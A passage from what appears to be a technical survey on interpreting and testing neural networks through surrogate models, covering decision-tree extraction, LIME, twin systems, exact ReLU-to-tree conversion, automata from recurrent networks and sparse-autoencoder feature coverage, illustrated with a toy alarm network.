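|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
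| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task and had fewer questions. But the questions were longer, so TREPAN's trees contained more individual conditions on three of the four tasks. The networks were tiny by current standards, with at most one hidden layer of 40 neurons.

Some of the fidelity arises because both models are accurate. On the protein task, two classifiers that are right on 94.1% and 91.4% of inputs must agree on at least 85.5% of them, even if they follow unrelated rules. On the promoter task, the tree matched the correct labels more often than it matched the network it was trained to imitate.

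### Sampling new inputs at each node

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can generate combinations that never occur in practice. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, preserve some of the relations between features by modelling the training inputs as a mixture of clusters. Within each cluster, every feature follows its own bell curve:

p(x) = sum over clusters j of φ_j × (product over features i of N(x_i; μ_ji, σ_ji))

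The weight φ_j is the share of inputs in cluster j, and N is a normal distribution with mean μ_ji and standard deviation σ_ji. The method then builds the tree as follows:

1. Start with a single node that always gives the most common answer.
2. At each end node, sample n new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to it, and label them with the network.
3. Find the feature and threshold that best separate the labels.
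4. Split the node where this separation helps most, and repeat until the tree reaches its size limit or no split helps.

Bastani and colleagues make step 2 efficient by sampling directly from the inputs that reach the node. They multiply each cluster's weight by the probability that an input from that cluster satisfies the path conditions, pick a cluster using the new weights, and draw each feature from the part of its bell curve that the conditions allow. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches it, getting 1,000 useful inputs takes about a million draws.

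For example, suppose the inputs to the example network form two equal-sized clusters centred on (0.3, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.8), with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each feature. About 84% of the second cluster has x1 above 0.7, compared with 0.003% of the first. Nearly all samples for the node "x1 > 0.7" therefore come from the second cluster, and none are wasted.

Step 3 uses Gini impurity, the formula that DeepGini applies to output probabilities. With two classes, if the network flags a share p of the inputs at a node,

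impurity = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (share of all inputs that reach the node)

With evenly spread inputs, the Gini impurity of the example network's outputs starts at 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.147. Splitting on whether x1 exceeds 0.74 lowers the total to 0.122, and hardly any other threshold does better. The next split is on whether x2 exceeds about 0.72. The resulting tree has a fidelity of 97.3%, higher than that of the tree with thresholds of 0.8, because it produces many more correct flags and only a few false ones.

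Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, a standard algorithm that doesn't generate new inputs. These are the F1 scores for imitating neural networks on classification tasks:

| Task | Sampling at each node | CART |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin diseases | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.842 | 0.820 |

Their method did better in all 12 comparisons, which also covered random forests (collections of many trees), numerical predictions and control tasks, but the margin was sometimes tiny. The breast-cancer dataset has 569 cases, so if about 30% formed the test set, the difference of 0.007 corresponds to roughly one case.

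Such comparisons also need trees of similar size, because a larger tree can imitate more detail. Bastani and colleagues varied tree size on two tasks, predicting diabetes risk and balancing a pole on a cart, and their trees had higher fidelity than CART's at every size tested. Their study with 46 graduate students used a diabetes tree with 31 nodes (15 questions and 16 answers) and a pole-balancing tree with 15 nodes. The students understood the diabetes tree better than a shorter list of rules. On a question about patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rules.

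The diabetes tree also revealed a problem in the random forest it imitated. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, had a lower predicted risk. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice on preventing diabetes. A hospital that relied on the forest might withdraw preventive care from the patients who benefit from it. Bastani and colleagues confirmed the pattern in both the forest and the data, so the finding doesn't rest on the surrogate alone.

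### Local surrogates

A small tree can't reproduce every detail of a large network. A local surrogate imitates the network only near one input, to explain that one output. The most popular method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, describe in four steps. For an image, they are:

1. Divide the image into segments.
2. Create variations in which some segments keep their pixels and others show only their average colour, and run the network on each variation.
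3. Give more weight to variations that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the network's probability for one class from which segments are present.

Step 3 commonly uses the weight sqrt(exp(−(d/w)²)), where d is the distance from the original and w sets the size of the neighbourhood. The coefficients from step 4 are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that the segment supports the class.

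In the example network, a local surrogate's coefficients depend heavily on the neighbourhood used to fit it. Near the input (0.9, 0.2), h2 is zero and the output score is x1 − 1.1. A surrogate fitted there gives x1 a coefficient of 1 and x2 a coefficient of 0, which is exact for small changes, but raising x2 above 0.7 would trigger a flag. If the neighbourhood covers the whole square with equal weights, both coefficients are 0.5. Depending on the neighbourhood, a user could conclude that x2 is irrelevant or that it matters as much as x1.

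Sokol and Flach found further problems using a photograph of a dog, which a network classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. LIME gave the two most important segments scores of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first segment visible, the probability was 77%, and adding the second raised it by 4 percentage points. The segments' effects overlap, which a weighted sum can't represent. The network's predictions also depend on the colour used to cover the hidden segments. When Sokol and Flach covered everything outside the first segment in black instead of average colours, the top two predictions became Siberian husky and chihuahua.

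A local surrogate can also fit poorly. Hall built three of them for a model trained on simulated data, and their R² values were 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40. The worst-fitting one gave the most weight to a feature that was pure noise. Hall could recognise this as an error because he had generated the data, but a user with real data would have only the low R² as a warning.

Regional surrogates lie between the local and global types. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) studies trees that divide the input space into regions and fit a separate linear formula in each. This suits ReLU networks well. Splitting the example network's inputs at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.5 gives four regions, and the output score is linear in each, so the surrogate matches it exactly, but a large network has far too many such regions for anyone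 to read.

### Twin systems

A person can also explain an output by pointing to a similar past case. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, describe systems that pair a network with a case-based reasoner, which answers a question by finding similar cases in a database. The network and the reasoner use the same data but run separately. For example, the network might predict a house's price, and the reasoner would then show a comparable house that sold for a similar amount.

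Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compare cases by how much each feature contributes to the network's output. The comparison has to reflect what matters to the network, because a house with the same floor space but in another city does little to explain the output. They note that this approach has something in common with white-box testing such as DeepXplore, but differs in mapping the network onto a separate model. Calculating the contributions usually requires access to the network's internals, not just its inputs and outputs.

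In the example network, the contributions of x1 and x2 to the output score are h1 and h2. Suppose the database contains the four inputs from the first table, and the network doesn't flag a new input, (0.9, 0.55). The nearest case by raw distance is (0.9, 0.8), which would be a confusing explanation because the network does flag it. The new input's contributions are 0.4 and 0.05, so the nearest case by contributions is (0.9, 0.2), whose contributions are 0.4 and 0 and which the network also doesn't flag.

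On seven tabular datasets, this method agreed with the network on an average of 99.0% of test cases, compared with 91.1% for raw distances. On image tasks, it agreed on 99.6%, compared with 84.9% for distances between activations. Kenny and Keane had first removed all training cases that the network misclassified, so that they could compare weighting methods cleanly. Leaving those cases in hardly changed the ranking of the methods but lowered overall agreement, so the 99% figures overstate how closely a twin with all its cases would match the network.

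Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) extend the definition in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* to cases that show what would or wouldn't change the output. For the input (0.9, 0.55), a counterfactual explanation is that the network would raise a flag if x2 were 0.71. A semi-factual explanation is that the network wouldn't raise a flag even if x2 were 0.69. Together they show the user that the boundary lies between these two values of x2.

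There is little evidence on whether such cases help people. Keane and Kenny found that fewer than 1% of papers on case-based explanation reported a controlled user study. In one later study that Keane and colleagues summarise, similar cases made a network's errors seem more reasonable to people but didn't improve their opinion of the network. For example, a network may read a 6 as a 0 because its training data contained zeros that look like sixes. Seeing those zeros helps an engineer find the cause, but the error may still be dangerous even if it seems reasonable.

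### Unstable trees and competing explanations

Tree surrogates are often unstable because a different first question changes everything below it. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree approaches the one their procedure would build with unlimited data. Even that tree may not match the network, because its size is fixed. The proof assumes that no two questions are tied for best. In the example network, questions about x1 and x2 are tied because the two inputs have the same role, so which comes first depends on chance.

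Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees for the diabetes model and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the corresponding questions were identical with 2,000 samples per node, and 67% with 20,000. The figures for born-again trees were 22% and 25%.

Surrogate trees with different splits can behave similarly. If one surrogate of the example network splits on x1 at 0.74 and then x2 at 0.72, and another splits on x2 at 0.74 and then x1 at 0.72, they have no split in common but disagree on only about 1% of inputs. Herbinger and colleagues therefore compare how two trees group a set of inputs, measuring the share of input pairs that both trees place in the same region or both place in different regions.

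Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. If x1 and x2 are always equal, the network raises a flag exactly when their shared value exceeds 0.8. The trees "flag if x1 > 0.8" and "flag if x2 > 0.8" then both have 100% fidelity, but they give different explanations for the flag. On inputs spread evenly over the square, each tree has a fidelity of 84%, which is lower than that of a tree that never raises a flag.

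Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019), in *Concept Tree*, warn that surrogates may choose arbitrarily among related variables. They trained a random forest on 134 economic indicators to predict whether US unemployment would fall. Their remedy is to group related indicators, such as those on the labour market, and let each question in the surrogate tree use indicators from only one group. With up to three conditions per question, a tree with expert-defined groups had a fidelity of 76%, compared with 72% for TREPAN. The margins of error were 4 and 6 points, so the difference in fidelity is too small to favour either tree.

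An engineer can test competing surrogates by looking for inputs on which they disagree, much as DeepXplore does with networks. The two single-question trees disagree on the input (0.9, 0.2). The network doesn't flag this input, so the tree that tests only x1 is wrong there, and the other tree is wrong on (0.2, 0.9). The right answer is easy to find because the network itself is the oracle for what a surrogate should output.

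A company could also abuse the freedom to choose among surrogates by publishing the one that makes its model look fairest. Hall mentions this kind of "fairwashing" as a known misuse of explanations. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, still list misleading, unstable and manipulable explanations as a problem.

Vidal and Ferry's survey covers a possible improvement: searching for the best possible tree instead of choosing one question at a time. Such problems are hard in general, but solvers for one major class of them have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. For the example network, the best tree with two questions uses a threshold of 0.733 for both inputs. Its fidelity is 97.33%, a negligible gain over the 97.31% of the tree built one question at a time. Searching for the best tree removes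 the arbitrary difference between the thresholds, but it doesn't help with correlated inputs, where several trees can be equally good.

### Rare inputs

Sampling at each node helps only after the tree has created a node for the rare behaviour. Suppose a network flags one input in 1,000 and the algorithm draws 1,000 samples at the first node. There is a 37% chance that the network flags none of them. In that case no question improves the tree's predictions on the samples, so the algorithm stops and returns a tree that never flags anything, with a fidelity of 99.9%. The surrogate would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one input in billions, like the 0xdeadbeef example.

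Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured fidelity on inputs outside the training range. He trained a network to predict California house prices using only areas in the middle 80% by income, then fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² was about 0.65 within that range. Outside it, R² stayed at about 0.65 in the richest tenth but fell to 0.29 in the poorest tenth. Users should therefore measure fidelity separately for each group they care about and include any rare cases they have in the fitting data, although neither step helps with rare inputs that nobody has thought of.

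### Matching the network but not the task

Eshbaugh also showed how far fidelity and accuracy can diverge. Using a dataset of medical insurance costs, he measured R² against the true costs for three models:

| Model | R² on true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 with respect to the network, but it predicted costs worse than a linear model trained without the network's outputs. Eshbaugh concludes that the surrogate did not reproduce the parts of the network's behaviour that made it better than a linear model.

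Some loss is expected, because a linear model trained directly on the costs is the best linear fit to its training data. But the gap of 0.11 is surprisingly large. If both linear models were least-squares fits scored on the same data, a gap of that size would mean that a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. This seems unlikely, so part of the gap probably comes from the fitting or from differences between training and test data.

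The housing experiment also shows that users can't tell from a fidelity score which of the two models to trust on the task. Fidelity was nearly the same in the middle income range and the richest tenth, but the surrogate's typical error was 0.20 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.09 smaller in the richest tenth.

These results count against using fidelity as evidence that a model is good, but someone looking for a network's faults needs a surrogate that reproduces them. For the example network, the rule "flag if x1 + x2 is above 1.6" has perfect fidelity and so reproduces the fault. The owners' intended rule, with a threshold of 1.5, has a fidelity of 95.5%, but an engineer who read it as a description of the network would miss the fault.

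## Surrogate models built from a network's internal states

A surrogate fitted to a network's outputs can miss a fault that none of the sampled inputs triggers. An engineer with access to the network's weights or activations can build a surrogate from those instead. For some networks this surrogate is an exact copy, and for others it provides a new list of coverage units.

### Exact conversion into a tree

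Each of the example network's four on/off patterns has its own linear formula for the output score:

| h1 | h2 | Region of inputs | Output score | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 and x2 at most 0.5 | −0.6 | never |
| on | off | only x1 above 0.5 | x1 − 1.1 | never |
| off | on | only x2 above 0.5 | x2 − 1.1 | never |
| on | on | both above 0.5 | x1 + x2 − 1.6 | if x1 + x2 > 1.6 |

An engineer can write this table as a decision tree that checks whether each neuron is on and then applies the formula at the leaf. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind. The tree's fidelity is 100% on all possible inputs, which testing a sample of inputs cannot establish. Three of the four leaves never raise a flag, so the tree simplifies to the 1.6 rule, and owners who wanted 1.5 could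 see the fault without running a test.

Exact conversion can reveal faults in trained networks too. As a toy experiment in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) trained a tiny network to compute the square of a number x between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree had 16 leaves, but many were impossible to reach. For example, one branch asked whether x was below 0.32 after establishing that it was below −1.16. Removing these left five leaves:

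| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Aytekin points out that the boundaries aren't symmetrical around zero, so the network hasn't learned that x and −x have the same square. The tree's formulas also show that the network's output is negative for every x between about −0.12 and 0.21, although no square is negative. A tester could find one such input by luck but wouldn't learn the whole range from it.

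Aytekin extends the result to any activation function, but the extension has little practical value for smooth functions. A smooth curve has infinitely many slopes, so even one neuron gives the tree infinitely many branches.

### Too many regions to read

The tree has one leaf for each on/off pattern that some input can produce. For a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the standard count:

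number of regions = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m neurons. (The formula assumes that the weights aren't specially arranged, and it counts regions over all real-valued inputs.) The example network gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Larger networks soon become unreadable:

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 56 |
| 2 | 100 | 5,051 |
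| 10 | 100 | about 19 trillion |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | 100 | 2^100, or about 10^30 |

The maximum number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick show that typical networks stay far below it. They estimate that a network with n inputs and N neurons in total has at most about N^n / n! regions on average when N is much larger than n, however many layers it has. To check this, they trained digit recognisers and counted the regions on flat two-dimensional slices through the space of images. The count started near N²/2, which is about 1,800 regions for three layers of 20 neurons, and changed little during training.

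The regions are "surprisingly few" only relative to an enormous maximum. With 10 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the estimate is still about 3 × 10^23 regions. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) describes enumerating a deep network's regions as prohibitive and instead estimates their number by sampling on/off patterns.

Aytekin suggests removing leaves that no training input reaches, and treating any later input that falls there as invalid if the application permits this. A training set of 60,000 images can reach at most 60,000 leaves, so the tree would become much smaller. But it would no longer describe how the network behaves in the regions without training inputs, which are what a tester most wants to know about. Each leaf of the full tree is one of the complete on/off paths described under path coverage, so a tester with too many paths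 to cover also has too many leaves to read.

The exact formula for a single region is still useful, and an engineer can compute it without listing any other region by running one input and recording its on/off pattern. Near (0.8, 0.75), the example network's score is x1 + x2 − 1.6, so the input misses the threshold by 0.05. A local surrogate such as LIME has to estimate such a formula from samples. But the exact formula applies only inside its region, so it doesn't show what happens after another neuron switches on.

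### NN2Rules

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, convert a network into a list of if-then rules. They restrict the inputs to categories, such as a colour that is either red or yellow. Their illustration is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe:

n1 = ReLU(4 × red + yellow + small + 2 × medium + 2 × big − 5)

n2 = ReLU(3 × red + 2 × yellow + 2 × small + 3 × medium + 3 × big − 5)

It classifies the tomato as ripe if n1 + n2 − 1 is at least 0. Each word stands for 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. The algorithm works forwards through the layers:

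1. For each neuron in the first layer, find the combinations of categories that switch it on or off. Here, a red tomato that is medium or big gives n1 = 1 and n2 = 1, and every other tomato gives 0 for both.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, combine the rules of the neurons that feed it and discard contradictory combinations, such as a tomato that is both red and yellow.
3. Substitute the earlier formulas into the new neuron and find when it is on.
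4. Repeat until the output neuron has its own list of rules.

The resulting rules classify a tomato as ripe if it is red and either medium or big. They match the network on every input by construction.

Lal and Mithal tested the method on four tasks, using networks with hidden layers of only six and three neurons. The full lists were often long:

| Task | Possible inputs | Distinct positive training examples | Rules in the full list | Rules that match any training data |
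|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Use of contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 |
| Acceptable cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 |

The income network has only nine hidden neurons, yet its exact rule list is seven times as long as a list of every positive training example. This is partly because the algorithm always processes features in the same order, which splits some simple rules into several narrower ones.

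Dropping the rules that match no training data shortens the lists and hardly lowers their overall fidelity. But the shorter list for nursery admission has 98.5% fidelity on all test inputs and only 53.1% on those the network gets wrong. For cars, the figures are 94.5% and 53.8%. The cars percentages are consistent with a total of only 13 errors, so they are imprecise, but the nursery list shows a similar drop. The removed rules were rarely needed, and many of them described the network's mistakes.

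A tree fitted to the outputs did even worse on the car errors, with a fidelity of 38.5%. Lal and Mithal call it TREPAN, but their simple version doesn't generate new inputs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the full algorithm would perform.

Numerical inputs are another problem because the engineer has to sort them into ranges first. If a network receives only "low", "medium" or "high" for x1 and x2, an exact rule list can't show whether the alarm threshold on the original scale is 1.5 or 1.6.

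### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. It can be unrolled into an ordinary network, but the equivalent tree grows with the length of the sequence. A finite automaton is often a better surrogate. It has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input.

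For example, suppose a network reads signals that are each 0 or 1 and keeps one number s, which starts at 0:

new s = 0.5 × old s + 0.5 × signal

It raises an alarm when s is above 0.7. Its owners want an alarm exactly when the last two signals were both 1. An engineer can call s low if it is below 0.5, medium from 0.5 to 0.7, and high above 0.7, then record the transitions on all sequences of up to four signals:

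| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | medium |
| medium | low | high |
| high | low | high (alarm) |

This automaton implements the owners' rule perfectly, but the network doesn't. On the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, s takes the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.4375 and 0.71875, so the network raises a false alarm. The automaton doesn't reproduce this error because 0.4375 is grouped with 0, although the same next signal leads from them to different states.

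Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, deal with this problem by refining the groups. They use an established learning algorithm, L*, to build an automaton from the network's classifications of particular sequences. They compare it with a second automaton, built by grouping the hidden states. They run the network on any sequence that the two automata classify differently. If the first automaton is wrong, L* revises it. If the grouping is wrong, they split a group. In the example, splitting the low state at 0.4 would separate the values that lead to a false alarm from those that don't.

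The procedure stops when the two automata agree, but agreement doesn't prove that either matches the network, because both could contain the same mistake. The search is still useful for testing. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used extraction to find sequences that some networks misclassified despite perfect scores on their training and test data.

### Coverage of states and transitions

A tester can also use the automaton's states and transitions as coverage units. Du, Xie and colleagues do this in two tools for recurrent networks, *DeepCruiser* (2018) and *DeepStellar* (2019). The tools run the training data through the network, keep the few directions in which the hidden states vary most, and divide each direction into equal intervals. Each cell of the resulting grid is an abstract state, so k directions with m intervals each give up to m^k states. The tools then record which states the training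 data visit and how often one state follows another.

The simplest criterion for transitions is

transition coverage(T) = (recorded transitions that T also takes) / (all recorded transitions)

Suppose the training data for the alarm network include the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The record then has seven transitions, counting those from a state to itself, and one of them goes directly from low to high. A test suite of (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) visits all three states and takes every transition except that one, which is the false alarm. State coverage is 100%, but transition coverage is 86%, and the missing transition shows the tester where the fault is.

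Every transition on the list is feasible because a training input has already triggered it, but the list misses any transition absent from the training data. Du, Xie and colleagues therefore add a criterion for states that no training input reached, much like boundary coverage for neurons. The score also depends on the size of the grid, just as multisection coverage depends on the number of sections.

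The DeepCruiser experiments used a speech-to-text system. Du, Xie and colleagues tested DeepStellar on four recurrent networks for speech recognition and image classification. They report 97% accuracy in detecting adversarial examples by comparing paths through the automaton. Their coverage-guided search also generated three times as many adversarial examples as random testing. Random testing is a useful control, but both results concern adversarial examples rather than ordinary mispredictions.

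### Sparse autoencoders

Neither exact trees nor small automata are practical for a large language model. Researchers instead translate its activations into features, which are directions in activation space that they hope correspond to readable concepts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each activation trace as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, the reconstruction of a trace h is

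ĥ = b + Dz

where the columns of D are the feature directions, z lists how active each feature is, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty, commonly λ times the sum of the activities in z. The penalty keeps most features at zero.

Suppose a dictionary for the example network has three features, "h1 alone" with the direction (1, 0), "h2 alone" with (0, 1) and "both" with (1, 1). Let b be 0 and λ be 0.2. The input (0.9, 0.8) has the trace (0.4, 0.3). The best sparse description uses only "both", with an activity of 0.3, and reconstructs the trace as (0.3, 0.3). This description is easy to read but leaves an error of (0.1, 0). The original network computes 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.1 and raises a flag. If the reconstruction replaces the trace, the score is 0 and the network doesn't raise a flag.

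The error arises here because the penalty shrinks the activities. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe several designs that reduce this effect by choosing which features are active separately from how strong they are. Some keep a fixed number of features per input, which adds another setting to choose. In one synthetic experiment where the true features were known, such a design recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 per input and 23.4% when it kept 50.

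### Replacing part of the model

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network. A transcoder approximates a component, usually a feed-forward layer, by using sparse features to predict the component's output from its input. This provides a readable substitute for both the component's computation and its output.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replace all the feed-forward layers of a language model with transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. They call the result a replacement model. Their largest replacement for a small 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts, so it can't stand in for the original in general.

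A local replacement model is used to study a single prompt, and it reproduces the original model's output for that prompt exactly. It reuses the attention patterns from the original run and adds an error term wherever the transcoders' output differs from that of the layers they replace. The match is exact only because the error terms contain everything the transcoders' features failed to explain. Because it copies the attention patterns, the replacement model also doesn't explain why the original model attended to one word and not another.

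To find out whether the features affect the original model's output, an engineer has to intervene on that model. In companion work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers gave the model a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This change in the answer is much better evidence that the features matter than a plausible label for each one.

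Such experiments have to keep reconstruction errors separate from the effect of the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the formula

edited trace = h + D(z′ − z)

where z′ is the changed list of activities. This adds only the change and keeps the original error. In the example above, leaving z unchanged then gives the original score of 0.1, as it should. Substituting the reconstruction would remove the flag even though nobody had edited a feature.

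A successful edit can still be misleading. In the example network, no real input can push h1 above 0.5. If an engineer sets the trace to (0.7, 0), the score is 0.1 and the network raises a flag, so the engineer could wrongly conclude that h1 alone can raise the flag on a real input. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models, where an edit changed the answer through a pathway that had been inactive before the edit. An engineer could also wrongly conclude that a feature has no role, because removing it may have no effect if another pathway does the same job.

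### Coverage of learned features

Unlike an uncovered neuron, an uncovered feature with a reliable label would suggest a topic for the next test.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use this idea to create training data. They run texts through a sparse autoencoder and take each feature's highest activity over the tokens of a text. A language model then decides which features are relevant to the task. Feature activation coverage is

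FAC = |F(generated)| / |F(anchor)|

where each F is the set of relevant features that exceed a threshold on at least one text. The anchor texts are a large collection that represents the task. This is neuron coverage with a different list of units, and the anchor texts keep features that nothing activates off the list.

The formula as printed can exceed 100%. If the anchor texts activate features A and B and the generated texts activate B, C and D, the score is 150% even though A is missing. Counting only features in both sets would fix this. The mistake doesn't affect the search for missing features, which compares the two sets directly.

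For each missing feature, Li, Wu and colleagues ask a language model to write texts that match the feature's description. They pick one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, show the model both as examples, and keep the new texts that pass the threshold. One feature responded to questions about robbery and another to questions about cheating in tests. A third responded to the word "According", so the researchers treated it as irrelevant to detecting toxic requests.

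They then trained models on the generated texts:

| Training data | Toxicity detection | Judging which answer is better | Following instructions (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0% | 62.9% | 1.8% |
| Full human-annotated dataset | 49.6% | 71.2% | 5.2% |
| Best of seven other synthesis methods | 58.8% | 72.8% | 11.1% |
| Texts for missing features | 62.6% | 76.2% | 21.3% |

The toxicity score, which measures how well the model ranks toxic requests above harmless ones, had a correlation of 0.95 with feature coverage. Li, Wu and colleagues also kept the number of generated texts at 200 and varied the share of missing features that these texts covered. Performance rose with coverage, so dataset size doesn't explain the result. They don't report a control in which the generator received equally varied topics from another source, so a greater variety of relevant topics might explain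 it.

The size of the advantage also depends on the settings. In the experiments on generation settings, the same language model reached at most 49.1% on toxicity detection, lower than several competing methods scored in the main comparison. Using more texts per feature raised the score, which may account for much of the difference.

These experiments measure the value of training data. They don't show that a test suite with higher feature coverage finds more faults, and no experiment comparing suites of equal size, as was done for neuron coverage, has established that claim. In the example network, a suite can cover the feature "both" without exposing the fault. The input (1, 1) activates this feature, and the network handles it correctly. The faulty input (0.8, 0.75) activates the same feature, so adding it to a suite that already contains (1, 1) doesn't increase coverage.

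### Rare, mixed and changing features

The number of features that a prompt set activates depends on the set's length and the autoencoder's settings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested one autoencoder with about 65,000 features and trained others that keep an average of 50 or 100 features active per token. At 50 per token, covering 65,000 features would take 1,300 tokens if no feature repeated. In practice it would take far more, because some features are very rare. A feature active on one token in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing in a prompt set of 100,000 tokens.

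Some features are dead, meaning they never activate. A tester can't tell them from rare features by looking at a coverage report. An anchor set removes dead features from the list, but also any rare feature that the anchor texts miss. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, exclude features that fewer than 20 of their reference prompts activate, because estimates for them are unreliable. This makes sense for steering a model towards a topic, but a tester who did the same would discard the unusual behaviour that coverage is supposed to find.

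A single feature can also respond to unrelated things. Joshi and colleagues show one that is active on Gaelic festivals, a legal breach and spectroscopic coverage. A text about any one of these would cover the feature, so the tester would not notice that the other two were untested. A general feature can also stay inactive when its concept is present because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues explain, a more specialised feature may take over part of its role.

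The unexplained error is a more basic limitation. In the example above, the flag on (0.9, 0.8) depended on the part of the trace that the features left out. A fault could also lie in that part, and full feature coverage wouldn't show that anything was missing. A tester could at least report the size of the error on each input and look more closely at inputs where it is large.

Finally, retraining an autoencoder on the same model and data can change its list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Standard quality scores offer limited help in choosing between such autoencoders. Chanin trained four similar designs three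 times each and could confidently tell the designs apart on only seven of 34 measures, given the noise between and within training runs.

A suite's coverage score can change with the dictionary used to measure it. With the example network's original three features, the suite (1, 0), (0, 1) scores 67% because it misses "both", which the alarm requires. If a second autoencoder found only "h1 alone" and "h2 alone", the same suite would score 100%, and the tester would not learn from the score that "both" was untested.

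## What each approach establishes about the deployed network

Suppose one engineer gives the example network's owners a test suite with 100% neuron coverage and no failures, and another gives them a decision tree with 96% fidelity. Both reports can be accurate even though the network misses 36% of the inputs that should set off the alarm (the 4.5% strip out of the 12.5% of the square with x1 + x2 above 1.5). This is how the approaches compare:

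| Question | Coverage testing | Surrogate that explains the network | Surrogate that replaces the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people examine? | The network, on chosen inputs | A second model | The model that makes the decisions |
| What access do they need? | Usually activations, plus a test oracle | Inputs and outputs, sometimes internals | The same to build it, then full access to the new model |
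| What do they get? | Failing inputs and a coverage score | Rules and a fidelity score | Rules and sometimes proofs |
| What can they claim? | The network fails on these inputs | The network's outputs match these rules on the inputs checked | The system has this property, under the proof's assumptions |
| What is the typical false reassurance? | High coverage means few faults remain | A sensible rule means a sensible network | The proof also covers cases outside its assumptions |
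| What happens as networks grow? | Recording and storing activations costs more | Fidelity falls or the rules become too long to read | Performance falls or proofs become too costly |

### Tests, scores and rules

A failing test establishes a fact about the deployed network. If the network doesn't flag (0.8, 0.75), it has failed on that input and will fail again whenever the input recurs. A coverage criterion or a surrogate may have helped the tester find the input, but the failure doesn't depend on either. The result applies only to that version of the network, so the tester has to run the input again after retraining.

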